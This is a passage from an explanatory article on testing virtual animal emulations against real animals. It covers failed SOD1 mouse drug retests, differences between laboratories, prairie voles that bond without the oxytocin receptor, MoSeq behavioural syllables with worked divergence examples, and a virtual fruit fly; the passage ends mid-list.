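| Celecoxib (anti-inflammatory) | 27 and 28 | 25% | 90 | 0.5% |
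| Creatine (food supplement) | 12 | 19.8% | 40 | 0.7% |
| Minocycline (antibiotic) | 7 | 15.8% | 48 | −0.6% |
| Ceftriaxone (antibiotic) | 20 | 10.7% | 63 | 1.0% |
| Riluzole (approved ALS drug) | 8 | 10.4% | 40 | 2.0% |

None of the eight had a statistically significant effect, although each retest had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. Celecoxib, creatine and minocycline also failed in trials with patients.

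Small samples do more harm when researchers publish only their successes. In the imaginary studies with four mice per group and both kinds of exclusion, a useless drug would seem to extend life by more than 5% about 18% of the time, which is half of the 36%. If five laboratories each test the same useless drug, the chance that at least one sees such a benefit is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%. If the other laboratories don't publish, a reader will find only the encouraging study. Alzforum (2008), which hosted a discussion of the findings among ALS researchers, suggested that mouse studies in other fields might have similar problems.

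Riluzole works slightly in people, so tests in a mouse that doesn't respond to it may miss real treatments. Scott and colleagues answer that a similarly small effect in mice, perhaps 1%, would be undetectable even with 50 animals per group. They estimate that consistently detecting the 3% difference in lifespan between females and males takes more than 200. They also admit that 23 copies of the gene may cause a disease so aggressive that only a drug acting directly on SOD1 could slow it. In that case, the retests would show little about whether a drug might help people.

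*Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* argues that chance and selective publication are unlikely to explain all the modest benefits seen in these mice. It suggests that the mouse may be a good model of the rare SOD1 form of ALS and a poor model of other forms. To reduce noise, *S[+] Apomorphine is a CNS penetrating activator of the Nrf2-ARE pathway* used an inbred version of the mouse in which sex and litter do not affect survival, and calculated that 13 to 15 animals per group would be enough to detect a 10% change. The original hybrid is still used, and *Modulation of ZnT-1 by Let7a unveils a therapeutic potential* justifies choosing it by describing it as the only validated mouse model for testing ALS treatments. So the retests discredited many of the drug studies but did not settle how good a model the mouse is.

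Selective reporting is at least as easy with emulations as with mice. A developer can train 20 versions of a virtual mouse from different random starting points, compare each with the same eight real mice, and publish only the one that matches best. Some of that match will be luck, so that version will match eight new mice less closely.

Small samples also create a problem for emulation tests that drug studies don't have. Someone testing a drug hopes to find a difference, which noise can produce, but someone testing an emulation hopes to find none, and noise can hide a real one. In the earlier example of eight mice and eight runs of the emulation, the standard error of the difference was 3 lever presses a minute. If the hungry mice average 20 presses and the emulation averages 15, the gap of 5 is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11, so the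 true gap could be more than half of the animals' rate. The tester could accurately report "no significant difference from real mice" even though the test was too small to find a serious failure. The tester should instead decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, say 3 presses, and pass the emulation only if the whole interval lies between −3 and 3.

### One experiment in three laboratories

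In 1999, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek found a problem that larger samples would not have solved. They ran the same behavioral tests on the same eight strains of mice in Portland, Albany and Edmonton, and tried to keep everything else the same too. According to *Can animal data predict human outcome?*, the supplier shipped the animals to all three laboratories on the same day, and the experimenters wore the same kind of gloves.

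The laboratories still got different results. One test used an elevated plus maze, a raised platform with two walled arms and two open arms. Anxious mice tend to avoid the open arms. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that the laboratory strongly affected how often mice entered the maze's arms, how long they stayed in the open ones, how far they walked in an open box and how much they weighed. The laboratory accounted for 16% to 33% of the variation in these measures that remained after allowing for the other factors in the experiment.

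Some differences between strains also depended on the laboratory. This was a more serious problem than a constant difference between laboratories, because if every mouse in Edmonton were a little less active, researchers could still compare strains there. One strain lacked a receptor for serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. *Moderate Neonatal Stress Decreases Within-Group Variation in Behavioral, Immune and HPA Responses* reports that, compared with normal mice, these mice were more active in the maze in Portland, tended to be less active in Albany and were about the same in Edmonton. Careful studies in the three cities would therefore have disagreed about what the receptor does.

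So the advice to compare how much an emulation and its original each change from their own baselines has limits. That comparison worked for the six laboratories in Atanasova's example, but it would not have worked for the missing receptor, because the change itself varied.

*Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity* notes that genetic strain had a highly significant effect on every behavior in the 1999 results, accounting for 30% to 80% of total variability, and that the experiment confirmed several known differences between strains. The laboratory mattered most for small genetic effects. An emulation's developer can therefore trust one laboratory's data more for large effects, such as how a day without food changes eating, than for subtle differences in anxiety.

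Many researchers concluded that laboratories should standardize even more. *Effects of home‐cage elevation on behavioral tests in mice* makes the usual case that uniform conditions reduce variation between animals, make treatment effects easier to detect and help laboratories reproduce each other's results. Automation is one way to standardize, because it removes much of the human handling. *Measuring Behavior in the Home Cage* cites an experiment in which automated cages in Aberdeen and Utrecht recorded consistent differences in activity between two strains.

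Others think strict standardization can make the problem worse, a view that *Can animal data predict human outcome?* discusses as the "standardization fallacy". Suppose deleting a gene makes mice enter 4 more arms of the maze in one building and 4 fewer in another, because of an unnoticed difference in noise or smell. Each laboratory tests 12 normal mice and 12 mutants. If entries vary with a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/12), or about 2.4, and neither laboratory gets a clear result. Strict standardization within each building might cut the standard deviation to 3 and the standard error to 1.2, but it would not remove the difference between the buildings. The two laboratories would then report highly significant effects in opposite directions.

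The proposed remedy is to vary conditions on purpose. If each laboratory in the example tested half of its mice under each condition, the two effects would cancel, and both would correctly conclude that deleting the gene has no consistent effect. Richter and colleagues tried this idea on existing data by regrouping mice so that each group contained animals from varied conditions. The mixed groups gave more consistent results than the uniform ones.

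Deliberate variation has been harder to do in practice. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* compared uniform and deliberately varied groups of two mouse strains in six laboratories. With both designs, the laboratory affected nearly everything the researchers measured. In one anxiety test, the difference between the strains reversed between Giessen and Munich. The researchers could vary only the factors they had thought of, and they may have missed the ones that matter, such as who handles the mice. An earlier experiment by Wolfer and colleagues had found that giving mice more interesting cages did not change how consistent results were between laboratories. About 60% of the variation in that experiment came from differences between individual mice in the same group. Deliberate variation is a sensible precaution, but testing in several laboratories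 is still the better check.

An emulation is more standardized than any laboratory experiment could be. Every run can start from the same state in the same virtual cage, so a million runs will produce very precise results, but only for that cage. If a developer fits a virtual mouse to recordings from Portland and checks it against held-out mice from the same colony, it may pass because it has learned how mice behave in Portland. Varying the noise or lighting in the simulation will help only if the training data included real mice's responses to such changes.

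The opposite error is also possible. If a tester in Edmonton compares the same virtual mouse with local animals and finds a mismatch, the model may still be a good copy of the Portland mice. To interpret the mismatch, the tester needs to know how well real Portland mice predict real Edmonton mice. This is called the noise ceiling, and it is the best score to expect from a model trained on the Portland data. If real mice from the two cities differ by 4 arm entries on average, an emulation that differs from the Edmonton mice by 5 is performing well.

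### Voles that bonded without the receptor

For decades, research on prairie voles provided one of the neatest explanations of a social disposition, pair bonding. The hormone oxytocin acts on the brain through its receptor, and prairie voles have far more of these receptors in the nucleus accumbens than related voles that don't form pairs. Drug experiments suggested that the receptor causes the bonding. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes how oxytocin infused into the brains of female voles made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and how a drug that blocks the receptor prevented this. Changing the number of receptors in particular brain regions had similar effects. By the mechanistic criterion, a model of attachment would have seemed to need something that performed the receptor's function.

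Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptors, and confirmed that a chemical that normally binds to the receptor did not bind in their brains. They housed each vole with a normal mate for a week, then let it choose between the mate and a stranger. Males and females from all three lines huddled mostly with their partners, much as normal voles did. They were also generally aggressive toward strangers, although males of one line showed no clear difference in aggression between stranger and partner. Mothers without the receptor raised some young, but their pups were underweight. Because the study used three separate mutations and two kinds of apparatus, a quirk of one line or one test is unlikely to explain the result.

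The finding does not show that the earlier researchers were wrong about normal voles. Berendzen and colleagues note that the drugs may also act on unidentified targets, in which case blocking the oxytocin receptor was not what prevented bonding. Oxytocin can also act through a receptor for vasopressin, a related hormone. But the results may differ because of when the receptor stopped working. A drug blocks the receptor in an adult brain that developed with it, while the edited voles never had a working receptor and may have developed another way to bond. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022) gives an example from zebrafish. Reducing the activity of a certain gene severely damages the blood vessels, but fish that lack the gene entirely look normal because other genes become more active. Berendzen and colleagues looked for similar compensation in their voles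 and found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but they could not rule out subtler changes.

Later experiments showed that the receptor does affect bonding. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025) tested voles after the shortest time together that normally produces a preference, six hours for females and five days for males. Normal voles preferred their partners, but voles without the receptor did not. After a longer period together, one day for females and seven for males, the difference in huddling disappeared. Even then, females without the receptor were friendlier than normal females to a strange male when their partner was absent. Annaliese Beery, a co-author of this study and the 2023 one, led a team that studied same-sex friendships using voles from the same laboratory. Voles without the receptor made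 friends more slowly, and the friendships were less stable, according to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*.

In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), all ten normal males preferred their partner after five days with a mate. Of nine males without the receptor, five preferred the partner, three strongly preferred the stranger and one had no strong preference. An average over all nine would have suggested a weak preference that hardly any of them had. Females without the receptor preferred their partners after six hours, which contradicts Sharma and colleagues' result, even though both studies came from the same laboratory. Both used small groups, and Long and colleagues had implanted optical fibers in the voles' brains to record activity, so it isn't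 clear which result would hold up. The evidence that the receptor speeds up bonding is therefore stronger for males than for females.

If testers had treated the older explanation as a requirement, they might have rejected an emulation that bonded without any equivalent of the oxytocin receptor. They might also have accepted one because it had a variable called "oxytocin" that rose when its partner was near. The edited voles show that an animal can have much the same disposition without the receptor. A different mechanism may be good enough for an emulation that only has to predict whom a vole will huddle with, but probably not for one meant to predict how voles respond to a drug that blocks the receptor.

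The timing of an intervention also matters for emulations. Switching off part of a trained network resembles giving a drug to an adult vole, because the rest of the network developed with that part working. Training a new network without the part resembles editing the gene, because the other connections can compensate for its absence. If switching the part off abolishes partner preference but training without it doesn't, the part is necessary to that network but not to bonding in general. Drawing that conclusion requires both procedures.

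The length of the test matters too. An emulation of the edited voles and an emulation of normal voles might look identical after a week with a partner. Testing both at six hours, one day, five days and seven days would be more likely to reveal a difference, as would introducing a stranger while the partner is away. The tester should also look at individual results, since an emulation in which every male has a mild preference would match the average of Long and colleagues' males without resembling most of them.

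### Warning signs and safeguards

| Failure | Warning sign | Safeguard when testing an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| The forced swim test detected known antidepressants but has a poor record with new compounds | All the cases used to check the test work in a similar way, and the name of the measure assumes a motive | Include interventions that reach the same result by different routes, and name each measure after what the animal does |
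| Treatments that extended the lives of SOD1 mice failed in larger retests, and several failed in patients | Small groups, large effects and no published failures | Fix the number of animals and the largest acceptable gap beforehand, report every version of the model, and retest the best one on new animals |
| Three laboratories ran the same tests and disagreed about the effect of a missing receptor | Very consistent results that all come from one laboratory | Test the original in several laboratories or under varied conditions, and measure how well real animals from one predict those in another |
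| Voles without the oxytocin receptor still formed pair bonds | The case for a mechanism rests mainly on interventions in adults, or on a test at a single point in time | Remove the part after training and also train without it, then test after several lengths of time and look at individuals |

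## Comparing behavior repertoires with machine segmentation

Most of the measures described so far are single numbers, such as lever presses per minute or the time a mouse spends near a cup. An emulation could match several of them and still spend the rest of its time moving in ways no mouse does. To compare everything two animals do, a tester has to divide continuous movement into units and count them. People can do this from video, but it is slow, and they tend to pick out the behaviors they already have words for.

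Motion Sequencing (MoSeq), which Sandeep Robert Datta's laboratory at Harvard introduced in 2015, finds the units automatically. These units, called syllables, are short, recurring movements such as a dart forward, a left turn or the start of a rear, in which the mouse stands up on its hind legs. Most last well under a second.

### From video to syllables

The original MoSeq uses a depth camera above the arena to measure the height of each visible point on the mouse. Software subtracts the background, finds the mouse, then centers and rotates each image so that the mouse always faces the same way. A left turn then looks the same wherever in the arena it happens.

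Next, the software compresses the images. A 60-by-60-pixel image contains 3,600 numbers, but many of them rise and fall together as the mouse stretches or bends, so principal component analysis can summarize them in about ten numbers per frame. According to *Towards Preclinical Validation of Arbaclofen (R-baclofen) Treatment for 16p11.2 Deletion Syndrome*, ten numbers keep about 90% of the variation, and MoSeq gives similar results from the raw pixels but needs far more computing.

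The last step fits a model that switches between simple rules of movement. Let *x*(*t*) be the ten numbers that describe the mouse's posture at frame *t*, and let *k* be the syllable in progress. Then

*x*(*t*) = *A*ₖ *x*(*t* − 1) + *b*ₖ + noise

Each syllable has its own matrix *A*, its own constant *b* and its own amount of noise. (The full model uses the previous three frames, which cover a tenth of a second.) A second equation gives the chance of moving from syllable *i* to syllable *j* between one frame and the next:

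*P*(*j* at *t* + 1, given *i* at *t*) = *π*ᵢⱼ

Suppose posture were a single number, the mouse's height in centimeters. A "rear up" syllable might have the rule *x*(*t*) = 0.8 *x*(*t* − 1) + 2. A mouse 4 cm high would rise to 5.2, 6.2 and 6.9 cm over the next three frames and level off at 10 cm. A "come down" syllable that replaced the added 2 with 0.8 would bring it back toward 4 cm. The fitting procedure has to find both the rules and when the mouse switches between them. It starts by assigning syllable labels to the frames at random, then alternates between refitting the rules to the current labels and relabeling the frames using the updated rules.

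A setting called *κ* (kappa) controls how long syllables last. Before the model sees any data, the expected chance that syllable *i* continues into the next frame is

(*αβ*ᵢ + *κ*) / (*α* + *κ*)

where *β*ᵢ is the syllable's overall popularity and *α* sets how strongly that popularity influences the transitions. If *α* is 10, *β*ᵢ is 0.02 and *κ* is 100, the chance is 0.911. A syllable that continues with probability *p* lasts 1/(1 − *p*) frames on average, which here is about 11 frames, or 0.37 seconds at 30 frames per second. Raising *κ* to 1,000 increases this to 3.4 seconds. The data also affect the durations, so researchers try different values until the typical syllable has the length they want. For mice this is usually about 0.4 seconds, because recordings of mice show abrupt changes in posture at roughly that spacing even before anyone fits a model.

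MoSeq's two main outputs are syllable usage, which is the share of all syllables that belong to each type, and a transition table, which shows which syllables tend to follow which. The table can matter more than the usage. *Q&A* (Datta, 2019) describes mice that froze and avoided the source when they smelled a chemical found in fox odor. They did this by reordering their ordinary syllables, not by producing new ones.

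### Tracked points and pairs of mice

Depth cameras work poorly when there are reflections or clutter, or when animals block each other from view. Many laboratories instead use software that tracks points such as the nose, ears and base of the tail in ordinary video. The tracked points jitter even when the mouse is still, and the original MoSeq registered this jitter as syllable changes. Smoothing the data removed the jitter but also blurred the real changes.

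Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024), in *Keypoint-MoSeq*, solved this by adding a layer to the model. The recorded points *y*(*t*) depend on the posture *x*(*t*), the mouse's heading *h*(*t*) and its location *v*(*t*):

*y*(*t*) = *R*(*h*(*t*)) [*C* *x*(*t*) + *d* + error] + *v*(*t*)

*C* and *d* turn the compressed posture back into body points, and *R* rotates them to the mouse's heading. The model estimates the size of the error separately for each point in each frame, so if the tail point suddenly jumps while the rest of the body stays still, the model can treat the jump as a tracking mistake. This version suits emulations well because a physics simulator already contains the exact position of every joint. It also works on motion-capture recordings of rats, where it found a syllable specific to pressing a lever.

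Weinreb and colleagues compared their method, keypoint-MoSeq, with B-SOiD, VAME and MotionMapper, which group frames by the movement around them. These three methods produced units with median lengths of 33 to 100 milliseconds. When a mouse reared, keypoint-MoSeq typically marked one change on the way up and one on the way down, while B-SOiD marked five to ten. Weinreb and colleagues were testing their own method, but they also checked it against data from motion sensors on the mice's heads, which none of the methods had used. The sensors recorded sudden changes at keypoint-MoSeq's boundaries and much weaker changes, or none, at the other methods' boundaries. All four methods captured the mouse's overall speed and height about equally well.

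Researchers usually study social behavior by segmenting each animal's behavior separately and then looking at what the other animal was doing. In a public set of recordings of a mouse meeting an intruder, keypoint-MoSeq always found at least one syllable specific to each of attacking, mounting and investigating. Each of the other methods did so consistently for only one of the three behaviors.

Ritter, Shipley and colleagues (2025), in *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, filmed 20 female mice alone and, four weeks later, in pairs. Of 32 syllables, 8 changed in frequency when another mouse was present. Most of the 8 were stationary movements such as rearing or raising the head, and only 2 differed in frequency between active contact and the rest of the session. By the paired sessions, the mice were older and had already seen the arena, which could explain some of the change.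 But Ritter and colleagues found similar effects in a second experiment with male mice and a break of about a minute between the two conditions. In that experiment, 7 syllables also differed in frequency between time near another mouse and time near an unfamiliar object, so novelty alone does not explain the result.

*Machine learning-enhanced behavioral profiling improves phenotypic screening in a genetic mouse model* (2026) applied a different clustering method to the three-chamber test, comparing 8 mice that lacked a gene linked to autism with 12 normal littermates. The mutants spent less time in active social behavior and more time inactive. A classifier distinguished mutants from normal mice with 66% accuracy, hardly better than the 60% achieved by calling every mouse normal. But there was a 96% chance that a random mutant would get a more mutant-like score than a random normal mouse.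 These figures suggest that the scores ranked the mice well but the cutoff was badly placed. The paper also gives the same figures for both rounds of the test, which may be a mistake. A tester who used such a classifier to judge an emulation would need to report both measures.

### Telling drugs apart

Syllables are useful for testing an emulation only if they change when the animal's internal state changes. Datta's team tested this in 2020 with 673 male mice. Each mouse received salt water or one of 15 psychiatric drugs, with 30 combinations of drug and dose, and then spent 20 minutes in an empty round arena. The team calculated how often each mouse used each of 90 syllables. They then trained a simple classifier on 90% of the mice and used it to predict which drug each of the others had received.

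The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Suppose 10 mice received a certain drug and the classifier labels 8 mice with that drug, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, its recall is 6/10, and its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| What the classifier received | F1 for naming the drug | F1 for naming the type of drug |
|---|---|---|
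| Syllable usage | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Older measures: speed, position, body length and height | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| The older measures, divided into syllables by MoSeq | 0.49 | not reported |
| Shuffled labels (chance) | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Part of the gain came from modeling how movement unfolds over time, as the third row shows, and the rest came from the detailed images. Syllables also separated drugs that are often hard to tell apart with the older measures. Haloperidol and clozapine both slow mice down, but haloperidol makes them rigid and clozapine makes them drowsy. The classifier could distinguish the two drugs even among mice moving at similar speeds.

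These results are encouraging but come from one strain of mouse in one laboratory over 12 weeks, and the researchers knew which mice had received which drug. The classifier was not tested on mice from another laboratory, and the three-laboratory experiment showed that the same test can give different results in different laboratories. The classifier was also less accurate when identifying the dose as well as the drug.

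The team then studied mice with a mutation in CNTNAP2, a gene linked to autism. These mice are hyperactive. Risperidone, which doctors prescribe for hyperactivity and aggression in autistic people, corrected their speed but did not fully correct their syllables. Of the 16 syllables the mutation had changed, risperidone brought 7 back to normal, partly corrected another 7 and left 2 unchanged. It also altered many syllables that the mutation had not affected. Another drug, sulpiride, corrected the mutants about equally well with fewer of these side effects. Only 4 mutants received risperidone and 5 received sulpiride, so the exact counts could easily change in a larger experiment.

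Like the treated mutants, an emulation could have a normal average speed but an abnormal mix of movements. A tester could check for this by training a classifier on real mice that are hungry, fed, drugged or undrugged, then using it to classify the condition of an emulation that has been through the same treatment. If the classifier labels a hungry emulation "fed", the emulation has probably not reproduced hunger's effect on movement.

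### Dopamine and the choice of syllables

The closest link between syllables and motivation comes from *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*. Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, in the brain's dorsolateral striatum while 14 mice explored an empty arena in the dark. Dopamine rose briefly during nearly every syllable, although the arena contained no reward. The rises were about as large as those when a mouse came across a chocolate chip.

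The size of a rise predicted what the mouse would do later, but did not indicate which syllable it was performing at the time. If a left turn coincided with a large rise, the mouse's choice of syllables became less predictable for the next few seconds, and it turned left more often over the next few minutes.

To check whether dopamine caused these changes, Markowitz and colleagues used light to release a natural-sized pulse of dopamine whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. The mice used that syllable more and kept doing so in later sessions without the light. When the pulses came only during the fastest versions of a syllable, the mice performed it faster. Not all mice learned, and those that did were mostly those whose behavior had already closely followed their own dopamine.

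A reinforcement learning model that chose syllables to maximize dopamine produced a transition table similar to the real mice's. This makes it plausible that even behavior that looks aimless depends on something like reward. But the model received the recorded dopamine as an input, so it does not explain why one turn brought more dopamine than another. Markowitz and colleagues say the signal could represent a reward, a mismatch between expected and actual events, or an output of the movement system, and their data do not distinguish between these possibilities.

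Counting syllables cannot show whether an emulation learns in this way. If a mouse turns left more often because left turns were rewarded, an emulation fitted to its recordings will also turn left more often, even if it has only stored the higher rate, like the emulation that kept pressing for devalued food.

### Scoring an emulation

A tester can use syllables to compare an emulation with real animals in five steps:

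1. Record three groups of real animals and the emulation in matching arenas, under the same conditions and for the same length of time.
2. Fit the syllables to the first group only.
3. Freeze the rules, so that a given syllable means the same movement for everyone.
4. Use the frozen rules to label the second group, the third group and the emulation.
5. Measure how far the emulation's usage is from the second group's, and compare this with the distance between the second and third groups.

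Freezing the model matters because syllable numbers are arbitrary. If the tester fitted a separate model to the emulation, syllable 7 might be a turn in the emulation and a rear in the animals. Researchers comparing real animals usually fit one model to all the conditions. For example, *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* used a single set of syllables for sessions with and without an object in the arena. A joint fit is riskier with an emulation, because any strange movements the emulation makes would help define the syllables.

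Frozen rules can also mislabel unfamiliar movements, because MoSeq must assign every frame to some syllable. If an overhead camera films an emulation that glides along without moving its feet, the software may label it as walking. So the tester should also measure how well the frozen rules predict each next posture. If they predict the postures of new real mice much better than those of the emulation, the emulation is making movements that the syllables do not describe. Fitting a joint model as a second check could then show what those movements are.

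A convenient measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ be the shares of syllable *i* in the two sets of recordings, and let *m*ᵢ be their average. The divergence is

½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

It is 0 bits when the shares are identical and 1 bit when the two have no syllables in common. Suppose there are only three syllables, walking, turning and pausing. Real mice use them in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the emulation in the proportions 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. The first sum is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.45) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.35) + 0, or 0.0093. The second is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.35) + 0, or 0.0091. Half of each adds up to about 0.009 bits. (Ritter and colleagues used a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which skips the averaging. It would give 0.036 bits here, and it becomes infinite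 if the emulation never uses one of the animals' syllables.)

Whether 0.009 bits is a large difference depends on the noise ceiling, which is how much two groups of real mice typically differ. If they differ by 0.010 bits, the emulation is as close to real mice as the two groups are to each other. If they differ by 0.001 bits, the emulation is nine times as far from real mice as the groups are from each other.

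The amount of data matters as well, because two samples of the same behavior never match exactly. If syllables were independent draws, two recordings of *n* syllables each, with *K* types and the same underlying usage, would differ on average by about

(*K* − 1) / (4*n* ln 2) bits

A 20-minute recording contains roughly 2,800 syllables. If these are sorted into 90 types, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.011 bits, more than the emulation's 0.009, but with three types it would produce less than 0.0003 bits. A divergence is therefore hard to interpret without the number of syllable types and the length of the recording. The real groups and the emulation should contribute equal amounts of data, and the tester has to decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable.

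Even a divergence of zero doesn't show whether two animals have the same goals. For example, an arena might have food at one end and a companion at the other. Mouse A keeps walking to the food, turning and pausing beside it. Mouse B does the same at the companion's end. The shares below are for walking, turning and pausing.

| | When hungry | After a full meal |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse A, which visits the food | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
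| Mouse B, which visits the companion | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

When mice A and B are both hungry, the divergence between them is zero, and their transition tables could match too. After a meal, A mostly rests while B keeps behaving as before, and the divergence is 0.13 bits. Recording where each mouse went would have revealed the difference before the meal, but it would not distinguish a mouse that visits the food end to eat from one that goes there because it likes the corner.

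The fitted MoSeq model is a useful baseline. Datta points out that it can generate a synthetic film of mouse behavior. Because the model was fitted to the syllable usage and transitions of real mice, it should score very well on both. But it has no hunger, no memory of other mice and no way to sense food. If an emulation cannot beat this baseline on held-out interventions, the comparison gives no evidence that it contains more of the animal's motives than the MoSeq model does.

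### Paths, proportions and human judges

Comparing syllable usage doesn't require an emulation to follow the same path as its original. The tracking error of the MIMIC-MJX rat, by contrast, measures how closely its body followed a recorded path. This is the right test for a model meant to copy given movements, but a poor one for an emulation left to behave on its own, because even two good copies of a mouse soon diverge. An emulation that did everything its original did, but ten seconds later, would have a large path error even though its syllable usage would be almost identical.

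A poor model can just as easily score well. A looped recording of a mouse would match the animal's usage and transitions perfectly, but it wouldn't react if someone moved a wall. So a tester should measure path error over short stretches that start from the same posture, compare usage and transitions over longer ones, and change the surroundings to catch a model that only replays what it has learned.

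Another way to judge overall resemblance is an embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. In the embodied version, observers judge whether a virtual animal behaves like a real one. Anthony Zador and colleagues, who proposed it, suggested matching the task to the species. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam.

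Human observers have some advantages over a fixed set of syllables. They can notice a foot that slides along the floor or a mouse that ignores a loud noise, even if nobody thought to measure those things. If they can also change the surroundings, they can test how the animal reacts. But people are easily impressed by lifelike movement, as the worm's brain in a fly's body showed. Datta calls humans "notoriously bad animal psychologists". Few observers would have noticed the seven syllables that risperidone only partly corrected.

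In an embodied Turing test, observers should see the real and virtual animals drawn as the same plain stick figure, or they may simply recognize computer graphics. They should also try to tell real mice from different laboratories apart, which gives a noise ceiling for human judgment. The test has to be large enough. If observers correctly pick the real mouse in 55 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so they may be guessing or may be right nearly two times in three.

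A tester can combine the two approaches by training a classifier to tell the emulation from real animals. If the classifier succeeds, the syllables it relied on show where to look for the fault. If it fails, the emulation resembles the animals in everything the classifier could measure under the recording conditions.

### When the score misleads

The score depends on how finely the software divides behavior. In the example with a divergence of 0.009 bits, walking and turning together made up 0.8 of the syllables in both the real mice and the emulation. A coarser model that merged these two syllables would give a divergence of exactly zero. Such merging can happen in practice. Weinreb and colleagues found one syllable for rearing when they used points from an overhead camera, but six when they tracked the mouse in three dimensions.

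Several choices affect the result:

- **The length setting.** *The dynamic state of a prefrontal–hypothalamic–midbrain circuit commands behavioral transitions* used a *κ* of 5, to match the abrupt changes in its own data. *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy* used 10,000, to make keypoint-MoSeq's syllables about as long as VAME's. The value has no fixed meaning across data sets.
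- **The amount of data.** Datta says that longer recordings produce more syllables, so there is no true number of them.
- **The random start.** Keypoint-MoSeq gives slightly different syllables each time it runs.

The developers reply that the number of syllables is arbitrary but the syllables themselves are not. When they ran the software on synthetic movement with no distinct units, it found none. Activity in the dorsolateral striatum changes as mice switch syllables, and damage to that area disrupts the order of syllables but not the syllables themselves. This is good evidence that the boundaries correspond to something in the brain, but it does not favor 25 syllables over 50. Weinreb and colleagues say that no single method is best, and they recommend fitting many models and either choosing the one that agrees best with the rest or repeating the analysis on all of them. Repeating the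 analysis is safer for an emulation, because a verdict that holds across 20 fits and a second algorithm is unlikely to result from the choice of settings.

Body shape can also distort the score. Datta acknowledged in 2019 that MoSeq could not correct for size, which ruled out comparing fat mice with thin ones. A virtual mouse with a slightly long back might seem to use the wrong syllables even when its movements are right. To measure this effect, the tester can make the virtual body follow recorded movements of real mice, as the MIMIC-MJX rat does, and label the result with the frozen syllables. Since the behavior is a copy, most of any divergence must come from the body or from imperfect tracking. The tester can then check whether the emulation diverges more when it acts on its own.

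As in the lever tests, leg weakness can be mistaken for low motivation. *Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury* found that injured mice used fewer syllables for accelerating forward and turning.

An overhead camera cannot capture the paws of a mouse that is grooming, wrestling or huddling with another, and these are among the most interesting social behaviors. The original MoSeq had no limb data. Weinreb and colleagues' version can use cameras below and beside the arena, and it fills in missing points by inferring the most plausible posture. In their tests, it coped better than the original when they deleted points for up to three seconds. However, it infers posture from past behavior, so it could make an unusual way of holding a companion look ordinary. A simulator also gives the exact positions of the emulation's limbs, which makes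 the comparison with real animals unfair. The tester should film the virtual animals with virtual cameras and run the same tracking software on the real and virtual footage.

The hardest problem is that one movement can serve different purposes. Hess (2020), in *'MoSeq' identifies drug-specific behaviors in autism mouse model*, quotes Valerie Bolivar, a researcher who was not involved in the drug experiments, as saying that people need extensive training to tell a mouse frozen in fear from one that is standing still for another reason. She recommends using MoSeq alongside traditional observation. Ritter and colleagues had the same problem when looking for syllables of social approach. Nearly every time the distance between two mice changed quickly, one of them was turning left or right and then running forward, but the mice used the same sequences to approach a companion and to leave it.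 An emulation that fled from every mouse it met could therefore use the same syllables as often as one that sought company.

Datta accepts that it is often hard to say what a change in syllables means to the animal. Ted Abel, another outside scientist whom Hess interviewed, replied that the work is meant to identify the effects of drugs, not to explain mouse behavior. That is a fair defense of MoSeq for drug screening, but a tester who wants to know about motives has to change the animal's hunger, the food or the companion and use syllables to measure the response. In social tests, it also helps to count syllables separately by what the other animal is doing and whether the two are getting closer or farther apart. For example, "turns and runs toward a trapped cagemate" is much closer to a social disposition than "turns and runs" alone.

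## Checking the mechanism inside the model

In March 2026, a video of a virtual fruit fly drew millions of views. The fly walked toward food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, then walked on and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems, the company behind the video, had connected an emulation of the fly's complete brain to a virtual body. The announcement, as it appears in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, credited the behaviors to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

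A brain model and a set of stored routines can produce the same movements, so nobody could check that claim by watching the fly or counting its behavioral syllables. A tester has to look inside the model to tell the two apart.

### The virtual fly and its borrowed legs

Within days the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The model repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

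1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. A brain model works out which other neurons fire. It has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a wiring diagram of a real fly's brain. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses the total, and fires if the total gets high enough.
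3. The software reads a handful of output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands, such as "turn", "go faster" or "groom".
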